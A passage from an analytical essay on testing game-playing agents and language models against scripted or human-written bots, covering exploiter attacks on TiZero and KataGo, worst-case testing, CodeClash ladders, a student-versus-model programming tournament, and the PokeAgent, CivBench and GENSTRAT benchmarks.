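If R scores from a position in which TiZero cannot score against itself, the regret is 1. Comparing the two in the same position matters because any team would probably concede if its opponents started with the ball in front of an open goal.

In positions chosen at random, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy outperformed it. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly. The built-in bots regularly passed to teammates in better positions, which TiZero tended not to do. Scripted bots can therefore reveal mistakes by an agent that would easily beat them in a full match.

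The 90% rate doesn't mean that TiZero often plays badly, because the method searches specifically for TiZero's mistakes and moves players freely, so some of the positions might never arise in a match. It also averages only four attempts per position and keeps the worst results, so luck probably inflates some of the regret estimates. Still, mistakes such as shooting into its own goal are worth fixing even if they are rare.

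### Objections to worst-case tests

Few rivals know an agent's complete policy, so results against typical entrants are more useful for predicting a tournament's outcome than results against the worst possible opponent. Worst-case results matter more when anyone can download the agent and practise against it. KataGo's attackers did this, and a person could then use what their program had found. The risk of being exploited also grows with the number of games, as the Pokémon players discovered.

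Some exploiters also have access that a real opponent would lack. Local best response needs the bot's probability of taking each action with every hand it might hold, and the attack on KataGo used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The Pokémon exploiters needed only a frozen copy of the agent to play against. Such results are easier to interpret when researchers report what the exploiter had access to and how many games it played. Researchers can also limit both to match a plausible opponent.

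A more practical difficulty is the computation needed to train exploiters. A scripted bot can test every new agent immediately, but each agent and each later version of it needs its own exploiter. Angliss and colleagues need a separate exploiter for every team an agent has trained on. It makes sense to start with attacks that need less computation, such as local best response or the strongest opponents already in the pool. If one of them succeeds, developers have found a weakness without training anything. If they all fail, training an exploiter may still be worthwhile for an agent that will face determined opponents.

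In mixed-motive games, it isn't clear what "worst case" should mean. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that scores highest also harms the agent most, but in the prisoner's dilemma these can be different opponents. The table gives an agent's score over ten rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, against an opponent that knows the agent's strategy and the number of rounds.

| Agent | Partner maximises its own score | Partner minimises the agent's score | Partner is a copy of the agent |
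|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 27 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 30 |

A selfish partner cooperates with Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the last, because defecting sooner would provoke retaliation. A purely harmful partner defects throughout, which lowers its own score from 32 to 14. Designers who tested only against the harmful partner would rank constant defection above Tit for Tat, by 10 points to 9, although constant defection never achieves the cooperation that the game makes possible.

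Melting Pot and Concordia therefore test agents with many kinds of partner, both when the agents being tested are the majority of players and when they are the minority. Uncooperative background players can still show whether an agent is easy to exploit, and cooperative ones show whether it can take part in an arrangement that benefits everyone. Adding an exploiter trained to maximise its own score would be useful, as long as designers also report how well the tested agent does with cooperative partners.

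## Human-written bots in tests of language models

In a game test, a language model can either play the game itself, reading a description of the position each turn and replying with a move, or write a program that plays, as people did for Axelrod's tournaments. Both kinds of test often use human-written bots as opponents, but beating the same bot takes different abilities in each.

### Playing the game and writing the player

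A model that plays move by move can respond to anything it detects during a match. Chinchilla did this in rock-paper-scissors by predicting each opponent's next move from the match so far. The main drawback is that playing this way is slow. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, a Pokémon benchmark and contest, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) found that the usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for language models, so they added a setting with almost unlimited time.

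A program runs without the model that wrote it, so researchers can play thousands of games without running the model again. But the program can adapt only in ways its code allows. Its results may also differ from how well the model itself would play, because a bug can make a model that understands the game well lose, and a model that plays badly may still know how to write a good search algorithm.

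Two 2025 studies used these different approaches in the prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose every move themselves in tournaments that included classic strategies such as Tit for Tat and Grim. The models were generally competitive. Google's exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even in tournaments with hostile opponents, where this badly hurt their results. Willis and colleagues instead asked models to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then simulated how populations of these strategies would evolve. The most successful attitude depended on which model had written the strategies.

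Neither result predicts the other. A model might write a ruthless strategy on request and still cooperate when it chooses its own moves.

### One expert bot in CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the program-writing tests described here. In each round, two models take up to 30 actions each to revise their programs, and then the programs play each other. The models receive the logs of these games before the next round. They can't see each other's code, and they keep no memory of earlier rounds except what they saved alongside their own code.

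The main experiment used eight models and six games, including poker, Core War and RobotRumble, in which programs control robots that fight each other. Every pair of models played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall Elo rating, 1389, ahead of GPT-5 at 1360. No model led in every game, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth in poker.

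These ratings compare the models only with each other. To compare a model with a human programmer, the first version of *CodeClash* included a RobotRumble match between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a bot written by an expert. Claude won none of the 150 rounds, even though it could revise its program after every round and the bot never changed.

One reason may be that the models made poor use of their logs. After losing a round, Claude won the next one less than a third of the time, compared with 71% of rounds overall. Part of this drop comes from opponent strength rather than poor adaptation, because a model loses more often to stronger opponents and then meets the same opponent again. The models' behavior between rounds is better evidence. Claude tested its changes in 56% of rounds, the highest share of any model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in about a fifth.

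The match shows that this bot was much better than anything Claude wrote in response to it. It doesn't show how large the gap was, because a model that was nearly good enough to win a round could also have scored zero. *CodeClash* still states in its 2026 conference abstract that top models "lose every round against expert human programmers". This claim is very broad for a result from one model, one bot and one game, and a later experiment by the same researchers contradicts it.

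### Climbing a ladder of human programs

For the later experiment, Yang and colleagues collected 58 human-written RobotRumble programs from a public leaderboard and 264 Core War programs from an online directory. They played every program against every other and ranked them by Elo from weakest to strongest. A model starts with the weakest program's code, plays seven rounds against an opponent, and moves on to the next-strongest if it does well enough. Its score is the rank of the highest opponent it defeats in the best of its five runs.

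Higher ladder scores are better. GPT-5 mini scored 57 in RobotRumble, which means it defeated the second-strongest human program, and 260 in Core War, where only four programs ranked higher. The table compares the ladder scores of four models with their Elo ratings from the main experiment, in which they played only other models.

| Model | RobotRumble: Elo against models | RobotRumble: ladder, of 58 | Core War: Elo against models | Core War: ladder, of 264 |
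|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

The ladder and Elo rankings are almost opposite for these four models, although Yang and colleagues describe the two rankings as broadly consistent. In each game, swapping two adjacent models in the ladder order would exactly reverse the Elo order. In Core War, GPT-5 mini had the lowest Elo rating of all eight models in the main experiment but the highest ladder score of the four.

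Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the ladder's format may explain the difference. A model on the ladder starts from a working human program and keeps its code from one opponent to the next. GPT-5 mini had played nearly 400 rounds by the time it met the 57th RobotRumble program, compared with 15 in an ordinary tournament. A model that rewrites much of its program every round has many chances to break working code. The Claude Sonnet models typically changed more than 400 lines a round, but nobody has tested whether this hurt their results on the ladder.

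The ladder also rewards adaptation to each opponent, because the human program stays the same for seven rounds and the model can study the logs after each one. GPT-5 mini's program kept changing and never went back to face earlier opponents, so a score of 57 does not mean that the model wrote one program that beats 57 others. The gap between the score and the number of opponents a single program can beat could be large, as it was for the specialised Core War programs in *Digital Red Queen*. Playing each model's final program, unchanged, against the whole ladder would show how much general skill the program has.

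The rule for moving up the ladder is also uncertain. According to the main text, a model must win most of its seven rounds, including the last. According to the appendix, it needs at least three wins, including the last round. A model with an even chance in each round would pass about 33% of the time under the first rule and 45% under the second.

Luck could matter more over a long climb. A model with a 97% chance of getting past each opponent would pass 56 in a row in about 18% of single runs, but at least one of five runs would succeed about 63% of the time. However, scores changed little when Yang and colleagues repeated the test for three models with a different set of programming tools and three runs instead of five. Four of the six scores were identical, and the others rose by one or two places. This suggests that particular human programs, rather than bad luck, stop a model each time.

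The program that stops a model's climb through the rankings may not be the hardest one left for that model. Core War has many rock-paper-scissors relationships between programs, so a model stuck at rank 205 might have beaten several higher-ranked programs if it had been allowed to skip the 206th.

### Student programs and model-written programs

Human programmers won more clearly in a tournament with a different design. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, Danassis and Goel (2025) used an assignment from a postgraduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each program runs a delivery company with two vehicles. It bids against a rival for 50 jobs, one at a time, and the lower bid wins. It then plans routes for the jobs it has won, and the company with more profit wins the match.

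A good bid takes into account future jobs as well as the cost of the current one, because a job that loses money now may bring a vehicle close to later jobs and make those cheaper. Programs can also try to predict their rival's next bid from its past bids.

The tournament included 12 programs by students, 5 simple baselines by members of a university laboratory and 40 programs by language models. The students and laboratory members wrote their programs before ChatGPT existed. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 each wrote ten programs, two with each of five prompting methods. Across 38,304 matches, the students' programs took the first five places.

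| Program | Place, of 57 | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Best student program | 1 | 96.6% |
| Best GPT-5 program | 6 | 85.2% |
| Best DeepSeek program | 17 | 70.9% |
| Baseline with a fixed bid | 18 | 68.9% |
| Best Gemini program | 21 | 61.2% |
| Best Claude program | 22 | 60.6% |
| Baseline with one vehicle | 40 | 32.8% |

The fixed-bid baseline estimates the average cost of ten made-up jobs and then bids that amount for every real one. It finished above 33 of the 40 model-written programs. Sixteen of them also finished below the one-vehicle baseline, which leaves its second vehicle idle and makes deliveries one after another.

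Danassis and Goel conclude that the human programs were clearly superior. This is fair for the best programs, but the twelve students were selected by their results. Eight had reached the quarter-finals of their class tournament, and the other four had won the most matches against the baselines. The model-written programs only had to run without known bugs. The students also had two to three weeks to write their programs, while the models wrote theirs in response to a few prompts.

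Other conditions favoured the models. They had 40 entries, so they had more chances to produce an exceptional program. The researchers had the models fix their bugs but did not fix the students' programs, and a student program that crashed lost the match. One student program crashed about 15 times in each tournament of 112 matches.

Results also varied greatly between programs written by the same model. DeepSeek's model wrote two programs from the same prompt, and one won 71% of its matches while the other won 12%. A test with only one program from each model could easily rank the models incorrectly.

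Danassis and Goel gave GPT-5 Pro the winning student's code to improve, and the new version finished tenth. On the CodeClash ladders, by contrast, models started with a weak human program and developed it until it could beat much stronger opponents. Weak code is easier to improve, but feedback probably mattered too. The ladder models received logs from every round, whereas GPT-5 Pro received only the code and a description of the task.

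Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may write considerably better programs. GPT-5 mini was already one place from the top of the RobotRumble ladder, so that ladder may not measure much more progress.

### Opponents in three newer benchmarks

Benchmarks in which language models make the decisions themselves also differ in their choice of opponents. In the Pokémon contest that Karten and colleagues ran in 2025, entries played against scripted bots, trained agents, language models and one another. The organisers kept several of their strongest agents private until the end so that nobody could reach the top by entering a copy of one.

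Language models did badly compared with specialised programs. The leading entrants all used reinforcement learning or tree search. Teams that built on the organisers' trained agents took 13 of the 16 places in the final brackets. FoulPlay, a search program independent of those agents, won one of the two brackets.

The mixed pool puts very different kinds of player on one scale, although the related agents in it may share weaknesses. The language models also had help from software that could look several moves ahead, so their results measure the model and software together.

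Karten and colleagues also compared 16 models' Pokémon results with their scores on 49 other benchmarks and called the abilities involved "nearly orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. The average absolute correlation was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. Pokémon seems to measure something the other tests miss, but these correlations are too high to be called "nearly orthogonal".

*CivBench* compares language models with a scripted opponent, the built-in AI of a modified version of Civilization V. Each game in its main study has eight players. The language model chooses the overall strategy, such as which kind of victory to aim for, and the built-in AI carries it out. The built-in AI's own strategy is rated 1500. A player with most of that strategy switched off, which picks technologies and policies at random, is rated 1339.

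The four best combinations of model and set-up were rated between 1491 and 1503, and none differed significantly from the built-in strategy. The built-in strategy was rated 161 points above the nearly random one, which means it should finish ahead in about 72% of comparisons. Having a strategy at all therefore gives only a fairly small advantage, presumably because both players use the same tactical AI. Matching the built-in strategy shows that a language model can set priorities as well as a script, but it shows hardly anything about whether the model could command an army.

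The ratings also depend on an estimate of who is winning. A game has hundreds of turns and only one winner, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict each player's chance of victory from the game state. This gives more information per game, but a strategy that looks weak until a sudden win could get too little credit. They partly correct for this by giving each game's actual winner the highest standing.

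In the main tournament of *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), language models play only each other, in new two-player card games with betting. A program generates the games by varying the deck, the order of play, the hidden information and the scoring rules. In one game, each player has three of eight cards and may pay to see one of the opponent's. The benchmark uses 50 such games and more than 40,000 matches between 12 models.

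GPT-6 Astra, one of three models added in September 2026, had the highest estimated strength, 0.72 chips per game above the average, but the estimates were uncertain enough that any of the next three models could have been better. Llama 3.3 70B was last, 2.56 chips per game below the average.

The average in a model-only pool is meaningful only within that pool. If Llama were removed and the differences between the other models stayed the same, each remaining model's strength relative to the average would fall by about 0.23 chips. Without playing any differently, Gemini 2.5 Pro would go from 0.16 chips above average to 0.07 below.

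Shadarevian and colleagues therefore also calculated exact equilibria for 27 games as reference points. They found that the leading models did as well as equilibrium play, while weaker ones lost to it. An equilibrium player is a much more demanding standard than a typical scripted bot, but breaking even with one doesn't prove that a model is hard to exploit, as the example of always playing rock showed.

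The models also played against fixed programs written by language models. In some matches the model could read a description of the program's strategy, and in others it had to work the strategy out for itself. Knowing the strategy improved the model's result by about 0.7 chips per game. The comparison separates noticing an opponent's habits from knowing how to profit from them, two skills that ordinary matches test together. However, each match was a single deal, so the models had little chance to learn a strategy that wasn't described to them.

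### Frozen bots, model-only pools and training data

Evaluators can compare results from different years by testing models against the same unchanged human-written bot. If a RobotRumble program defeated every model in 2025 and a model beats it in 2026, models have improved at beating that program. In a pool that contains only models, ratings can stay the same even when every player improves.

Model-only pools have the advantage of not reaching a ceiling, since some model must lose each match. Designers can also make the games harder. In *GENSTRAT*, the difference in strength between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 over the eight hardest. *GENSTRAT* used the models' results to help decide which games were hardest, which could exaggerate the increase. But the difference was still 5.2 chips over the eight games in which later play mattered most, a selection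 that didn't use those results.

Human-written bots have another weakness when the agents are language models. Many are on public websites, along with discussions of how they work, so a model may have seen them in training. This can affect a result in two ways:

- **The model may know its opponent.** Tit for Tat and Grim are in textbooks, so a model that responds to them well may be recalling advice instead of working out a response. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round, partly to make memorised answers less useful.
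- **The model may copy a strong player.** A model on the Core War ladder could reproduce a famous program from memory. That would still be a legal way to win, but it would say little about whether the model can design a new one.

Access to an opponent's code doesn't automatically help a model win. Yang and colleagues repeated the Core War tournaments with three models and let each read the code its opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99.3% of rounds, but its share of rounds won fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 read it in only 12.8% of rounds, and its share rose by 7.8 points. Because one model's gain is another's loss, these changes don't show whether all three improved. But they suggest that having seen a bot's code in training may help a model less than one might fear.

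Danassis and Goel make a similar argument from a model's failed attempt to improve the winning student's program. They argue that if a model can't use a good solution it is given, a vague memory of one is unlikely to help. This is reasonable, but it rests on one attempt by one model. The student programs are also now public, so future models may train on them.

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a newly generated game, but it can still use general knowledge of betting games, as Shadarevian and colleagues intend. Designers who want to keep human-written opponents could commission new bots after a model's training has ended. If the model did much worse against these than against equally strong old bots, a likely explanation would be that it had seen the old ones in training.

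### Scoring people against the same opponents

A win rate against a bot is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. *PokéChamp* (2025) presents a Pokémon agent that uses a language model and won 84% of its games against the best scripted bot available. Its estimated rating against people was between 1300 and 1500, which put it in the top 10 to 30% of competitive players, a ranking that readers could not have inferred from the 84% alone.

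A simple remedy is to have people play the same opponents under the same rules. *PokeLLMon* (2024), which describes an earlier Pokémon agent, includes such a comparison. The researchers first entered a scripted bot in online matches against people, then used it to test language models. The models are now very old, but the method is still useful.

One way to use the human results is to place random play at 0 and people at 100%:

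scaled score = (agent's win rate − random player's win rate) / (people's win rate − random player's win rate)

| Player | Win rate against the bot | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.8% | 100% |
| MaxPower, a simple scripted player | 10.4% | 16% |
| LLaMA-2 | 8.0% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 5% |
| Random player | 1.2% | 0% |

LLaMA-2 won only 8% of its games against the bot, but ordinary players won more often than they lost. The bot was therefore not too strong to be a useful opponent, and the models were poor at the game.

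The figure of 59.8% needs care because online ladders usually match players with similar ratings, which pushes win rates towards 50%. The people who met the bot were therefore probably close to its level, and a random sample of players, or a group of experts, could have done very differently. The choice of people matters in the same way as the choice of bots. In the other half of the 2025 Pokémon contest, agents raced through the opening of a Pokémon adventure game. The winning agent took 40 minutes, half as long as the average human player but more than twice as long as the best one, who took 18.

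People and agents should also get the same amount of practice. The people in the Pokémon matches probably played the bot without preparation, whereas a model on the CodeClash ladder gets seven rounds and all the logs. A fair human comparison for that ladder would give programmers the same starting code, logs and number of rounds against each opponent.

Testing a bot against human players takes more of people's time than running another model, but the time needed can be modest. The 254 human games against the Pokémon bot lasted about four minutes each, or 17 hours in total. As long as the bot and the rules stay the same, later researchers can compare new agents with those results without recruiting more players.
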